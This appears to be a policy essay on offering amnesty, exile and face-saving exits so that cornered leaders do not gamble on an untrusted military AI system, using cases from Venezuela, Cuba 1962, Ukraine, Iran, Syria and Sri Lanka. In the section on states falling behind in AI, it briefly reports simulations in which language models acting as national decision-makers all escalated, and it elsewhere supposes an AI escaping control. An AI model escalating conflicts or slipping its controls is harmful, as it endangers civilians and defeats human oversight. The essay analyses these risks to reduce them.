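In *Venezuela's Bolivarian Armed Force*, Trinkunas (2021) describes how complicity spread through the country's officer corps. Promotion and good postings depended on loyalty to the government and to senior officers. To succeed, officers had to go along with government policies and sometimes with their superiors' illegal business, including drug trafficking in some cases. Others ignored the wrongdoing to keep their jobs, and feared that a new government would blame them too. Senior officers also knew that Argentina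 and Peru had prosecuted officers and cut military budgets after their transitions. Trinkunas expected the officers to "hang together for fear of being hung separately". Much of this complicity may have come from greed rather than a deliberate strategy, but it still discouraged defection.

To persuade officers to abandon a leader, an amnesty has to cover what they fear. In Venezuela, officers feared prosecution for violence, corruption, smuggling and failing to stop other people's crimes. They also feared losing their jobs and the military's place in the state, which a promise not to prosecute does not protect. Drug trafficking is harder to cover because foreign courts can try it despite a domestic amnesty. Majalla's *Why Venezuela's Regime Hasn't Collapsed* adds that an amnesty must be comprehensive enough to survive later challenges in domestic and international courts.

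Atrocities are the most difficult crimes to cover. UN policy opposes amnesties for them, but governments still grant them. Mallinder (2018) found that 22% of the amnesties in a database of conflicts and peace processes gave immunity for international crimes. A law that doesn't cover atrocities can still reduce the number of officers who expect to be left out if it excludes only those who ordered or committed listed acts, and states plainly that serving alongside them is not an offence.

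### Venezuela's offer to the military in 2019

In January 2019 the opposition leader Juan Guaidó declared himself Venezuela's interim president and tried to win over Nicolás Maduro's armed forces. His supporters gave soldiers and police copies of an amnesty bill. According to Caracas Chronicles' *Guaidó’s Amnesty Offer* (2019), it promised that anyone who acted in defence of the constitution would face no civil, administrative, criminal or tax consequences once a transitional government was in place. The article called the bill "seriously undercooked" as a legal text. Crisis Group's *Venezuela’s Military Enigma* (2019) adds that Guaidó guaranteed future employment.

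By September about 1,400 officers had crossed into Colombia or Brazil, all of them around the time of a February attempt to bring in humanitarian aid. The defence ministry put the professional forces at between 95,000 and 150,000, so roughly 1% had defected. When Guaidó called for an uprising on 30 April, a small number of low-ranking soldiers joined him, along with one important general, the head of the intelligence service.

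Guaidó said 80% to 85% of army officers wanted political change. He had reason to exaggerate, but even a much lower figure would mean far more officers wanted change than acted on it, as expected when officers face a coordination problem.

Military counterintelligence kept officers apart by using wiretaps and informers against them. Oswaldo García Palomo, a retired National Guard colonel, slipped back into Venezuela in January 2019 to organise a revolt, and the government said it had watched him since he arrived (Bloomberg's *The Push to Pry Generals From Maduro Hits a Snag* (2019)). That June, a naval captain accused of plotting died under torture.

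The offer was also poorly suited to the people it was meant to persuade. Ordinary soldiers earned a little over $2 a month, so they had little to lose, but few of them commanded anyone. The generals who could have brought down Maduro controlled ports, mines and food imports, and many had crimes to answer for. An exiled general quoted in Noema's *Exiled general* said senior officers feared arrest and conviction if Maduro fell.

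Some junior officers took offence at the amnesty offer. Trinkunas reports that many felt they had done nothing wrong, and that an amnesty only for those who switched sides implied the opposition had already judged them guilty. They also thought the opposition was asking them to pick a side rather than uphold the constitution. Crisis Group concluded that the opposition should stop trying to split the military and bring it into the negotiations as an institution. Officers could then move together under orders, which would avoid the coordination problem, but the most compromised generals would also have a say in the terms.

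### The proposal of late 2025 and the law of 2026

In November 2025, with American warships off Venezuela's coast, the economist José Morales-Arilla proposed offering Maduro and others responsible for crimes against humanity safe passage to a country where they felt secure. Officials who had been corrupt or had committed lesser crimes would receive amnesty if they broke with him. Oppenheimer endorsed the plan in *An Exit Plan for Nicolas Maduro from Venezuela*, arguing that the threat of force made it more promising than earlier attempts. In the example's terms, the warships raised q and the amnesty would have raised S.

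When American forces seized Maduro about six weeks later, most of his officials kept their posts under Delcy Rodríguez. They did not have to abandon him to survive, so the episode does not show whether the plan would work.

On 19 February 2026 Venezuela's National Assembly passed an amnesty law for people the authorities had prosecuted over protests, elections and other political events, not for regime officials. Many of those prosecuted had committed no real crime. The law nominally goes back to 1999, but Verfassungsblog's *Venezuela’s Amnesty Law* (2026) calculates that the events it lists cover only about 20 months. The law excludes serious human rights violations, homicide, drug trafficking and crimes against public property, and bne IntelliNews' *Venezuela passes amnesty law but excludes opposition leaders* notes that these exclusions could apply to regime officials as much as to opponents.

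Venezuela's amnesty law also excludes military rebellion, and therefore many of the soldiers who turned against Maduro. According to DW, people involved in the 2019 uprising do not qualify. Nor does Juan Carlos Caguaripano, who led about 20 men in a raid on an army base in 2017 and declared a rebellion. His wife told Latin America Reports that the law left out those who had suffered the most persecution and torture (*Families of military members criticize Venezuela's new amnesty law as exclusionary*, 2026).

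By 25 March the courts had approved 8,084 applications, according to official figures cited by EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency. Only 302 of these approvals were for people in detention, and most of the others lifted restrictions such as travel bans. In late April Rodríguez suggested that the law had served its purpose, and some courts then apparently stopped accepting applications, according to Human Rights Watch's *Venezuela* (2026). On 10 May the prisoners' rights group Foro Penal still counted 457 political prisoners, 187 of them from the military.

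Human Rights Watch also criticises the law for requiring the authorities to delete information about beneficiaries from their records without preserving those records for future investigations. The deletions could therefore help officials who ordered wrongful arrests, even though the law gives them no amnesty.

In November families of jailed soldiers were still demanding an amnesty (Montero, *Familiares de militares presos en Venezuela exigen amnistía tras cumplir condenas*). On 1 December Rodríguez promised pardons for people who had joined opposition protests, without saying who would qualify. About 300 political prisoners remained, according to ABC News' *Delcy Rodríguez says Venezuela will issue pardons in December for protest participants* (2026).

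An officer elsewhere who is considering defecting could learn from this that a promise of amnesty protects defectors only if the revolt succeeds. Guaidó never controlled the courts, so his bill protected nobody. Seven years later Maduro was gone, but the people in charge had been on his side and had no reason to reward soldiers who had rebelled.

### Amnesties in civil wars

The best cross-national evidence concerns amnesties that governments offer to rebels. *Deals with the Devil?* (Dancy 2018) examined amnesties in internal wars since 1946. Amnesties helped resolve a conflict only when they came after the fighting had ended, and they worked better as part of a peace agreement. Those that covered serious human rights violations had no observable pacifying effect.

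Of 297 amnesties aimed at ending civil wars, 60% came while fighting continued, often to persuade rebels to defect. These wartime amnesties did not make wars more likely to end and were associated with longer ones (Dancy, in *The Impact of Amnesties on Violence and Peace*). Dancy attributes this to rebels seeing such an offer as a trick or a sign of weakness.

This counts against expecting an amnesty to end a war by itself. But governments may turn to amnesties in wars that are already hard to end, and the 2018 study's adjustment for this can't be perfect. The study also measures whether wars end, not how many people leave. An amnesty could draw away a few hundred fighters without changing a war's outcome, but a few departures could stop an AI plan that depends on a dozen specialists.

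Kim (2026) also uses Dancy's data and finds that rebels facing legal risk abroad are more likely to obtain an amnesty at home. The estimated probability of an amnesty covering serious crimes rose from about 9% before 1998 to 28% afterwards for groups with foreign bases, but fell from about 18% to 6% for purely local groups. Among groups with foreign bases, the yearly probability was about 1% where the ICC was not involved in the host country and above 20% at the highest levels of involvement.

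One of Kim's examples is the Chadian rebel leader Mahamat Nouri, who lived in France until the authorities there arrested him in 2019 over alleged crimes against humanity. He then sought legal guarantees from Chad's government and went home under a 2022 agreement that included an amnesty.

Legal pressure abroad makes exile less reliable for a ruler but, by inference, it could make the ruler's officers more willing to accept an amnesty at home, provided they believed the promise. Kim found that rebel leaders who returned under an amnesty generally escaped punishment, but those leaders presumably returned because they had good reason to expect that.

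### Sparing the first to confess

Competition authorities face a similar problem with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices, because every member is protected if all stay silent. Since 1993 the United States has automatically spared the first company to confess, if it comes forward before an investigation begins and meets conditions such as not having led the cartel or forced others to join. Companies that confess second can still face heavy fines, so each has reason to confess before the others do. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The increase shows that companies respond to the offer, but not how many cartels it prevents.

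Ali (2014), in *The Effects and the Effectiveness of the International Criminal Court*, proposes a similar programme for atrocity crimes. It would offer leniency to lower-level perpetrators who came forward, but not to their leaders. In Ali's game-theoretic models, this makes committing crimes less worthwhile for leaders and gives prosecutors better evidence. Ali expects these effects to break up the structures behind the crimes, but calls the results preliminary and says they need empirical testing.

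A single confession can expose a cartel, but a single defection rarely brings down a regime. An amnesty for only the first officer to leave would protect A in the example but do nothing for the other five. A better design would protect everyone who left before a certain point and give the most to those who left earliest. The European Union treats cartels similarly, exempting the first company to come forward from any fine and giving later ones progressively smaller reductions.

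An officer who comes forward is also in much more danger than a company that confesses, because the regime may torture defectors. Officers therefore need a way to accept amnesty in secret and escape before the regime finds out.

### Offers to the people an AI system needs

No evidence yet shows how engineers would respond to an amnesty offer, so applying lessons from officials and soldiers to AI is inference. The ruler in the hypothetical civil war has an AI model but still depends on people to run it.

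| Whose cooperation the plan needs | What they can withhold | What an offer to them would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operators | Electricity, cooling and access to the servers | Safe passage for them and their families |
| Engineers | The work of adapting the model and keeping it running | Residence and work abroad, and amnesty for earlier cyber operations |
| Holders of credentials | Passwords, encryption keys and cloud accounts | Rapid evacuation, since the regime may use force to get the keys |
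| Commanders who link the system to weapons | The connection and the authority to fire | Amnesty for past acts, and a pension or a post in the new army |

Most of the technical staff have probably not committed atrocities, so an amnesty may matter less to them than getting their families out. Given how Venezuela's junior officers reacted, it would be unwise to address the staff as criminals. The message should be that they are free to leave, but that they will lose the offer if they help connect the system. As with offers to rulers, nobody should get more for giving up a more dangerous system.

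These specialists also face less of a coordination problem than the six commanders. An engineer who leaves with the only copy of a key can stop the plan alone. Suppose the plan needs one person from each of the four groups, and each has a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The probability that the plan goes ahead is then 0.8^4, or 41%. If the offer doubles each person's chance of refusal to 40%, that probability falls to 13%. But if two people can do each job and the regime needs only one of them, the probability rises to about 50%. Outsiders should therefore concentrate on the people who are hardest to replace.

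An amnesty aimed only at soldiers could make matters worse. The ruler in the hypothetical turned to AI partly because officers were deserting, and each further desertion would give the ruler another reason to use it. Outsiders should reach the technical staff and the commanders who control the weapons before, or at least while, they encourage the rest of the army to leave.

Amnesty works less well as AI takes over the jobs in the table. If an AI system can do the work of two of the four groups, only two are left that might refuse, and the chance that the plan goes ahead rises from 13% to 36%. If it can do the work of three, the chance is 60%. An AI system that reads officers' messages could also make it harder for them to plan to leave together. The offer will have the most effect before the ruler's staff install the system, while the regime still needs people who can refuse.

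## Face-saving exits in crises between states

Exile and amnesty protect people who give up power or abandon the side they served. But a leader who backs down in a crisis between states usually hopes to stay in office. Exile doesn't help such a leader, who needs terms that voters, generals or party colleagues will accept. If the only terms available are humiliating, the leader may prefer to risk a larger defeat. This suggests that the leader might take that risk by giving military decisions to an untrusted AI system.

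### The golden bridge

Negotiators often call this kind of exit a "golden bridge". *The Art of War* doesn't mention such a bridge, though many people credit the idea to Sun Tzu, as Past Wisdom's *Build your opponent a golden bridge to retreat across* does. The book's seventh chapter advises a commander who has surrounded an army to leave it a way out and not to press a desperate enemy too hard. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Rethinking Sun Tzu* (2017), prominent Western strategists often attribute phrases to Sun Tzu that do not appear in his work.

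The phrase "golden bridge" is European. The late Roman writer Vegetius reports a saying of Scipio Africanus, the general who defeated Hannibal, that an army should build a road for a fleeing enemy. In the 1530s Rabelais recommended a bridge of silver, and John Clarke's 1767 English translation of Vegetius changed Scipio's road to a golden bridge.

The original advice to leave an enemy a way out was meant mainly to make him easier to defeat. Vegetius explains that soldiers who see a way out think only of running, which makes them easy to kill. Du Mu, a ninth-century commentator on Sun Tzu, advises showing the enemy a road to safety and then striking. A modern leader may suspect that an off-ramp is a similar trap, so the offer has to come with some reason to believe that no attack will follow.

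### Audience costs

A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may be punished for it at home. The political scientist James Fearon called this penalty "audience costs" in the 1990s. Levy, McKoy and colleagues note in *Backing Out or Backing In?* that it can range from lower popularity to removal from office and, at worst, prison or execution. The prospect of this penalty makes threats more believable but failed threats harder to abandon.

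Suppose a leader values a settlement at 40 and a gamble on AI at 35, as in the earlier example. If backing down also loses the leader support worth 10, the settlement is worth only 30, and the leader gambles. If something reduces that loss to 4, the settlement is worth 36, and the leader accepts it even though the other side has conceded nothing more.

Secrecy can make it easier for a leader to back down by hiding the concession from people who would object. A new justification lets the leader say that the facts have changed. A mediator can propose the terms, so that the leader accepts a neutral proposal instead of an enemy's ultimatum. Reciprocal steps give the leader a gain to announce alongside each concession.

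Some scholars doubt that audience costs matter much. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a series of great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had decided the outcome. But leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down may avoid making threats. Because the largest penalties would then rarely appear in the historical record, researchers have turned to experiments.

### How the public judges leaders who back down

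In Michael Tomz's 2007 experiment, 1,127 American adults judged a president's response when one country invaded another. When the president stayed out without making a threat, 33% disapproved. When the president threatened to intervene and then stayed out, 49% disapproved, so breaking the threat raised disapproval by 16 percentage points. According to Levy and colleagues, 72% of respondents based their disapproval on the president "saying one thing and doing another".

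Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found that a president who dropped a threat lost less support when he cited new information as the reason. Levy and colleagues then divided 2,226 people into six groups and also tested the opposite reversal, in which a president promised to stay out and then sent troops. The president lost support either way, but lost more by dropping a threat than by breaking a promise to stay out. Citing new information also helped more after a dropped threat, and respondents even rewarded a president who did so.

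This asymmetry is discouraging for promises to restrict AI. If it carries over to them, which nobody has tested, a leader who has threatened to fight on and also promised never to let AI control weapons would lose less support by breaking the promise than by dropping the threat.

Other experiments suggest that leaders have some control over the penalty. Trager and Lynn Vavreck found in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011) that presidents could change its size through rhetoric alone. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf found in *Is There a Trump Effect?* that Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for an empty threat, and that he could reduce the penalty by saying backing down was in America's interest. Leaders also seem to lose less approval over a compromise they proposed themselves, so a mediator might do well to let the cornered side present the terms first.

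Most of this research uses American respondents. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston ran a survey experiment in China and found that people were more willing to accept a retreat in a territorial dispute if their leader appealed to the country's peaceful identity or accepted UN mediation. Retreating under an American military threat was less popular.

In all these experiments, people read a few sentences about a crisis in which no rival politician attacks the leader's excuse. A leader may also survive a 16-point fall in approval. For an authoritarian leader, the audience that matters may be a dozen colleagues who know the facts and want to take over.

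### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, privately suggested withdrawing them if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly added a second demand, that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

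That day a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had earlier agreed to answer such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible, but he did not order the strike. He replied publicly to the first offer only, saying the United States would give assurances against an invasion if the Soviets removed the missiles under UN supervision.

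That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months, but only if Moscow kept the assurance secret. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October. He tried to put the understanding about Turkey in a letter, but Robert Kennedy handed it back and said that such a document could one day damage his own career.

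| | Non-invasion pledge | Assurance about Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Public letter | Spoken, with no signed record |
| Who could use it at home | Khrushchev, who could say he had saved Cuba | Khrushchev, but only among colleagues who knew |
| How the other side could check it | Only by waiting to see whether an invasion came | By seeing whether the missiles left |
| What happened | Fidel Castro refused inspections, so Washington never made it formal | The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963 |

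Secrecy let Kennedy make a concession that would have angered Turkey, other NATO allies and his critics in Congress. But it shifted the political damage to Khrushchev, who appeared to have retreated in exchange for a promise. Castro was furious that Moscow had settled without him, and China accused Khrushchev of acting recklessly and then surrendering.

The secrecy later hurt the United States. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1988 that it had misled colleagues, allies and successors into thinking that firmness alone had worked. Kennedy had not told his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, who became president a year after the crisis.

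Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964. A long indictment drafted to justify this said that the Cuban venture had damaged Soviet prestige and forced the country to accept American terms. But most of the complaints concerned failed farm policies, constant reorganisations and his habit of ignoring colleagues. Cuba probably weakened him without being the main cause of his removal. The men who removed him had also approved the withdrawal, and senior ones knew about the secret American concession on the Jupiter missiles, but this did not stop them from criticising him over Cuba.

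The deal was enough of a face-saving exit to end the crisis and keep Khrushchev in office for two more years. After his removal, he lived on a pension until his death in 1971. If he had expected to be executed after losing power, as he might have been under Stalin, he would have had more reason to refuse the deal.

### An off-ramp for Vladimir Putin?

Russia's failure to take Kyiv in 2022 started a dispute over whether the West should help Putin find a way out of the war in Ukraine. In June, French President Emmanuel Macron said that Russia must not be humiliated, so that a diplomatic exit would be possible once the fighting stopped. In October, President Joe Biden said he was trying to work out what Putin's off-ramp might be, and warned of nuclear war.

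Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, replied to Macron that such calls could only humiliate France. He and others argued that territorial concessions would reward the invasion and invite another. The historian Timothy Snyder objected that Putin did not need other countries to save his face, because he controlled Russian television and could declare victory whenever he liked.

The Russian retreat from Kherson that November is a partial test. Putin had declared the region part of Russia six weeks earlier. According to Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024), American intelligence had put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon at 50% if Ukraine trapped Russian troops there. Roughly 30,000 soldiers were able to withdraw across the Dnipro. Russia's commander in Ukraine recommended the retreat on television and the defence minister approved it, while Putin did not appear in the broadcast.

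The retreat fits Snyder's argument, since Putin gave up a regional capital without any Western concession and kept power. But his troops could withdraw, so the episode cannot show what he would have done if they had been trapped. It also involved only one city, and losing Crimea or the whole war would have been much harder to explain away.

The two sides were partly arguing about different concessions. Leaving an army a line of retreat, or letting its government describe the result as it likes, rewards aggression far less than ceding territory does.

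### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April. The talks that followed used almost every face-saving device described above. On 12 June, Iranian media said that under a draft agreement Iran would keep its right to enrich uranium and its control over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, while American officials said that Iran's nuclear programme would be dismantled (RFE/RL's *Iranian Foreign Minister Says US Deal With Tehran Is Within Reach*).

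Pakistan's prime minister announced the deal two days later, before either party did. Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed it on 17 June in separate countries. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, said he had given permission despite having a "different view". That statement left him free to blame others if the deal failed.

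The text, which Axios transcribed from an official's briefing (*READ*, 2026), did not declare a winner. It paired concessions, with the United States lifting its blockade in proportion to the shipping that Iran let through. It also mentioned at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction. Iran promised only its "best efforts" to let ships pass through the Strait of Hormuz, free of charge for 60 days. According to Curlee and Tabatabai's *Fighting While Talking* (2026), Washington presented this as a path to an open waterway, while Tehran claimed it as recognition of Iranian control.

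The ambiguity made the agreement easier for both sides to sign, but on 25 June an Iranian drone hit a cargo ship, and by mid-July the agreement had collapsed (Michigan Public's *The U.S. and Iran blow past red lines* (2026)). Kennedy's pledge on Cuba was also vague, but it survived because nothing tested it from day to day, whereas every ship in the Strait of Hormuz was a test of who controlled the strait.

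Curlee and Tabatabai also think that the early American concessions led Tehran to expect more. The main objection to off-ramps is that they encourage such expectations. This case partly supports that objection, although disputed terms and attacks by each side's allies may have been enough by themselves to wreck the deal.

After reports in August that Iran and the United States had extended their truce, a senior Iranian source said that there was nothing to extend because, in Tehran's view, the deal had never had a start date (Hafezi (2026), in *Iran, US not discussing ceasefire extension, senior Iranian official says*). With this wording, Iran could keep negotiating without appearing to grant Washington more time.

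In late October Vice-President JD Vance wrote to Iran's national security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, proposing direct talks, and Iranian representatives indicated that the letter had helped revive negotiations (Open Magazine's *US-Iran Talks Continue as JD Vance Pushes for a New Ceasefire* (2026)). *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reports that, after his party's heavy losses in the midterm elections, Trump gave his clearest sign yet that diplomacy might avert another round of fighting. On 3 December Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials to coordinate contacts with Tehran, and the next day Pezeshkian said Iran was still ready for dialogue (The Jerusalem Post's *JD Vance coordinates diplomatic outreach to Iran through Qatar, UAE*).

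None of the memorandum's 14 points mentions AI. The case is evidence about how governments save face, and any conclusion about what would keep a government from gambling on AI is an inference from it.

### What could a state falling behind in AI be offered?

A state losing a war could accept a ceasefire or a mutual withdrawal, but a state that stops racing to build advanced AI because it is losing may become permanently dependent on its rival. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, teams cut back on safety to improve their chances of winning, and they take more risk the worse they expect a rival's victory to be. Making losing more bearable should therefore make the race safer.

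Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that democracies first secure a lead in AI, then offer their adversaries a share of its benefits if they give up competing. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that leading states share AI's benefits with countries that accept safety rules and help prevent the spread of dangerous systems. Both plans mainly concern stable governments, so the idea that they could restrain a desperate one is an inference.

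A leader would find Amodei's version hard to defend at home, since it would mean admitting defeat. Mutual limits are easier to present as a bargain between equals. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and neither had to concede that the other was ahead. The agreement had no means of verification.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain why verification is so difficult. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. No comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. AI is also digital, private companies lead its development, and it may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz describe a more modest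 option, confidence-building measures, which Michael Horowitz and colleagues proposed in 2020 as a way for leading countries to be more open about their military AI research.

Inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use. That would help limit the size of new systems, but it would not reveal a copied model or whether a general had connected one to a missile battery.

Shared access is easier for the lagging state to check, because it can use the system every day. But the provider could cut off access after the lagging state had dismantled its own programme. Suppose the lagging state has a 20% chance of catching up by abandoning safety precautions. If catching up is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, the gamble is worth 20. Shared access worth 30 is better only if it has more than a two-in-three chance of lasting. Putting the chips on the lagging state's territory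 would make continued access more reliable, but the provider could do little if that state used them for military purposes.

Verification also conflicts with secrecy. In 1962 a handful of people could keep the assurance about Turkey secret, and Moscow could still confirm that the missiles had gone. A secret limit on AI would need inspectors inside data centres, so hundreds of people might know about it. A leader who could accept limits only in private might have to choose between terms nobody can check and terms the public will hear about.

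An off-ramp also needs someone who can stop the escalation long enough to take it, as Kennedy did when he did not retaliate for the lost plane. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which five language models, including GPT-4, acted as national decision-makers. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and later tests on 12 newer models found similar risks. These crises were simulated, and the models are now old. But a government that has already given an AI system authority to retaliate may not have time to take an off-ramp, so the offer should come before it grants that authority.

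## When the leader's own safety is not what is at stake

The proposal's first premise is that some leaders gamble because defeat would ruin them personally. Exile and amnesty can ease that fear. But a leader may be just as desperate because defeat would expose their ethnic or religious group to massacre, end their country's independence or destroy a cause they would die for. And a leader who would gladly retire may depend on generals and ministers who have no safe place to go.

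In the earlier comparison of exile with a gamble on AI, defeat meant ruin only because the ruler would be killed or imprisoned. If the ruler instead mainly fears a massacre of their people, exile would keep the ruler safe but leave the massacre as likely as before, so the gamble would still look attractive. A more reliable promise from the host would hardly help, because it would protect only the ruler.

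Such a ruler has a reason for caution that a purely selfish one lacks, because an AI system that escaped control could kill the people the ruler is trying to save. Evidence of that danger might change the ruler's mind, unless the ruler expects those people to die anyway. This point and all the points about AI below are inferences, since none of these cases involved a leader deciding whether to hand power to an untrusted AI system.

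### Zelensky's refusal to leave Kyiv

As Russian troops approached Kyiv in February 2022, the United States offered to evacuate Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The Associated Press reported that he had asked for ammunition, "not a ride". Biden administration officials denied it, and Zelensky did not confirm the line until 2026, according to CBS News' *Zelenskyy confirmed asking for "ammunition, not a ride"* (2026), by the reporter who broke the story.

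This was a good offer by the standards of exile, because no international court was seeking Zelensky and his Western allies had no reason to hand him to Russia. Remaining in Ukraine put his life in much greater danger, so fear for himself cannot explain his decision. In an anniversary address published by the office of the President of Ukraine (2026), he said Ukrainians had known that "we have no other Ukraine". A patriotic speech four years later is weak evidence of what he was thinking at the time, but his decision to stay is consistent with putting the country first.

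Leaving might also have helped Russia win. When President Ashraf Ghani fled Afghanistan in August 2021, the Taliban took Kabul the same day. His army was already collapsing, but allies of a country under attack should still be careful about urging its leader to leave.

Refusing exile can therefore be courageous, and it doesn't show that a leader is reckless. Zelensky took a great risk by staying, but he asked for weapons that his own soldiers could control. A government facing conquest might one day consider using an AI system that nobody can vouch for. Its allies could make that less tempting by supplying weapons it can trust, which would do more good than offering its president exile.

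### Syria's Alawites after Assad

The Alawites, a religious minority of about a tenth of Syria's population, filled much of the officer corps under the Assad family, who were also Alawites. Many other Alawites stayed poor and had no share in power. After the 2011 uprising, the government told Alawites that it alone could save them from annihilation. Many supported it more to protect their community than out of belief, according to *Violations against civilians in the coastal and western-central regions* (2025), a report by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria.

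Bashar al-Assad's flight to Moscow did nothing for his former soldiers. The new authorities declared an amnesty for conscripts and opened centres where former soldiers could hand in their weapons and register. More than 120,000 people did so in the coastal provinces of Latakia and Tartus. But according to the *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* (2026), the amnesty covered only those without "blood on their hands", and some who registered later died or were under arrest after security sweeps. Others stayed away because they feared revenge, and some joined new loyalist groups with at least 2,000 fighters in total.

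On 6 March 2025, Assad loyalists attacked government forces who were trying to make an arrest near the Syrian coast, then surrounded bases and police stations across the region. The government sent reinforcements, including former rebel factions that it barely controlled. Over the next few days, members of these forces and armed civilians massacred Alawites in many towns and villages. About 1,400 people died, most of them civilians. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria found that the killings followed a systematic pattern, but found no evidence that the government had planned them. Human Rights Watch reported that some government forces evacuated civilians or tried to stop the abuses.

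A loyalist attack set off the massacres, after 14 years of war in which Assad's government had committed most of the worst crimes. His exile was not the only cause, and a battle for Damascus might have killed more people. But the known efforts to arrange his departure included no protection for the people who would face revenge. Communities other than his own were also in danger. In July 2025 more than 1,700 people died in violence around the southern city of Sweida that mainly affected Druze and Bedouin communities, according to UN News' *Syria* (2026).

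Assad left his supporters behind, so he was probably not fighting mainly for them. A commander who does care about a threatened minority could now point to the killings of Alawites on the Syrian coast after Assad fled as a reason to reject any deal that protects only its leaders.

### The Tamil Tigers in 2009

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam fought for a separate Tamil state in Sri Lanka. In January 2009 the army captured their headquarters, and the Tigers retreated towards the coast with as many as 365,000 civilians, whom they would not let leave.

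*Pawns of Peace*, a 2011 evaluation of Norway's peace efforts, describes how Norway and the United States tried to arrange a surrender. Ordinary fighters would get an amnesty and surrender to the UN or the Red Cross. Foreign governments would help civilians and support a political solution. The top leaders would get no amnesty, but they would go to the capital, Colombo, with international guarantees for their well-being. One of the Tigers' representatives thought that 25 to 50 leaders might be able to go abroad with their families. The Tigers' leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, rejected the proposal as "unacceptable".

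Devotion to the cause is one explanation. Prabhakaran had reportedly told his followers to shoot him if he ever gave up the demand for a separate state. But the diplomats involved thought the leaders were living in a "dream world", counting on India, Western governments or a miracle to save them. The leaders also had reason to distrust promises of safety. In May two senior Tigers arranged with the Sri Lankan president's brother to cross the front line under a white flag, and within hours both were reportedly dead of gunshot wounds.

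More than 30,000 civilians may have died in the last months of the war. The army shelled zones the government had declared safe, and the Tigers fired on people trying to escape. A movement willing to shoot the people it claimed to represent would probably not reject an AI system just because it endangered those people.

The Tigers were secular, but Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, may be a religious example. In September 2001 the United States demanded that the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden. Doing so was probably Omar's best chance of keeping power, but he said it would betray Islam. He may also have doubted that the Americans would bring down his government, so his case too combines conviction with a possible misjudgement of the odds.

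### Mugabe's generals

Robert Mugabe had governed Zimbabwe for 28 years when he lost the first round of a presidential election on 29 March 2008. The next day he told his security chiefs that he would announce his resignation on television. The military chief, General Constantino Chiwenga, replied that the choice was not Mugabe's alone. He said the army could take control to keep Mugabe in office, or Mugabe could contest a run-off, with officers directing the campaign against the opposition.

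Mugabe agreed to the run-off. Over the next three months, militias guided by 200 senior officers beat and killed opposition supporters. More than 80 people died, hundreds of thousands lost their homes, and the opposition candidate withdrew. This account comes from a Washington Post article based on one participant's notes, which two other people corroborated. Moss (2013) reprints the article with his testimony to the US Senate in *A Robust and Nuanced U.S. Policy Response to Zimbabwe's Narrow Democratic Window*.

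Moss says the military leaders were desperate to protect their privileges. The Insider's *The men who told Mugabe to stay put*, a Zimbabwean article drawing on the US embassy's view, says senior figures wanted to protect their futures. That could include avoiding prison. One of the powerful commanders it names, Perrence Shiri, had led the army brigade that massacred civilians in western Zimbabwe in the 1980s.

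Personal fear and greed still explain this gamble, but they were the generals' rather than Mugabe's. A better retirement offer to Mugabe would have changed nothing, but offers to the officers might have helped (see *Amnesty for officials and soldiers who abandon a leader*). In a similar regime, the ruler's backers might have the most reason to enlist an AI system.

### Outside guarantees for the losing side

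The best-known research on collective fear is about civil wars. Walter (1997) argues in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that these wars are hard to settle because peace requires the two sides to merge into one state with one army. Countries can keep their weapons after a war with each other, but a side that disarms after a civil war can no longer defend itself or enforce the agreement. This commitment problem can keep both sides fighting even after they have agreed on everything else. Walter proposes that an outside power protect both sides while they disarm.

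Walter tested this on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. A settlement counted as successful if it ended the war for at least five years.

| Civil wars | Number | Successful settlements |
|---|---|---|
| No serious negotiations | 24 | 0 |
| Negotiations without an outside guarantee | 11 | 2 |
| Negotiations with an outside guarantee | 6 | 6 |

The two exceptions, Colombia and Yemen, fit the argument because neither side had a large army of its own to disband. Ethnic divisions and the presence of a mediator had little or no clear relation to the outcome.

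Nigeria's civil war shows how a generous offer can fail without a guarantor. Mobs killed thousands of Igbo people in northern Nigeria in 1966, and the mainly Igbo southeast seceded the next year as Biafra. The government promised the Igbo an amnesty, a fair share of public jobs and mostly Igbo police in their own areas. But the Igbo still feared a massacre if they stopped fighting, and no outside power offered to prevent one.

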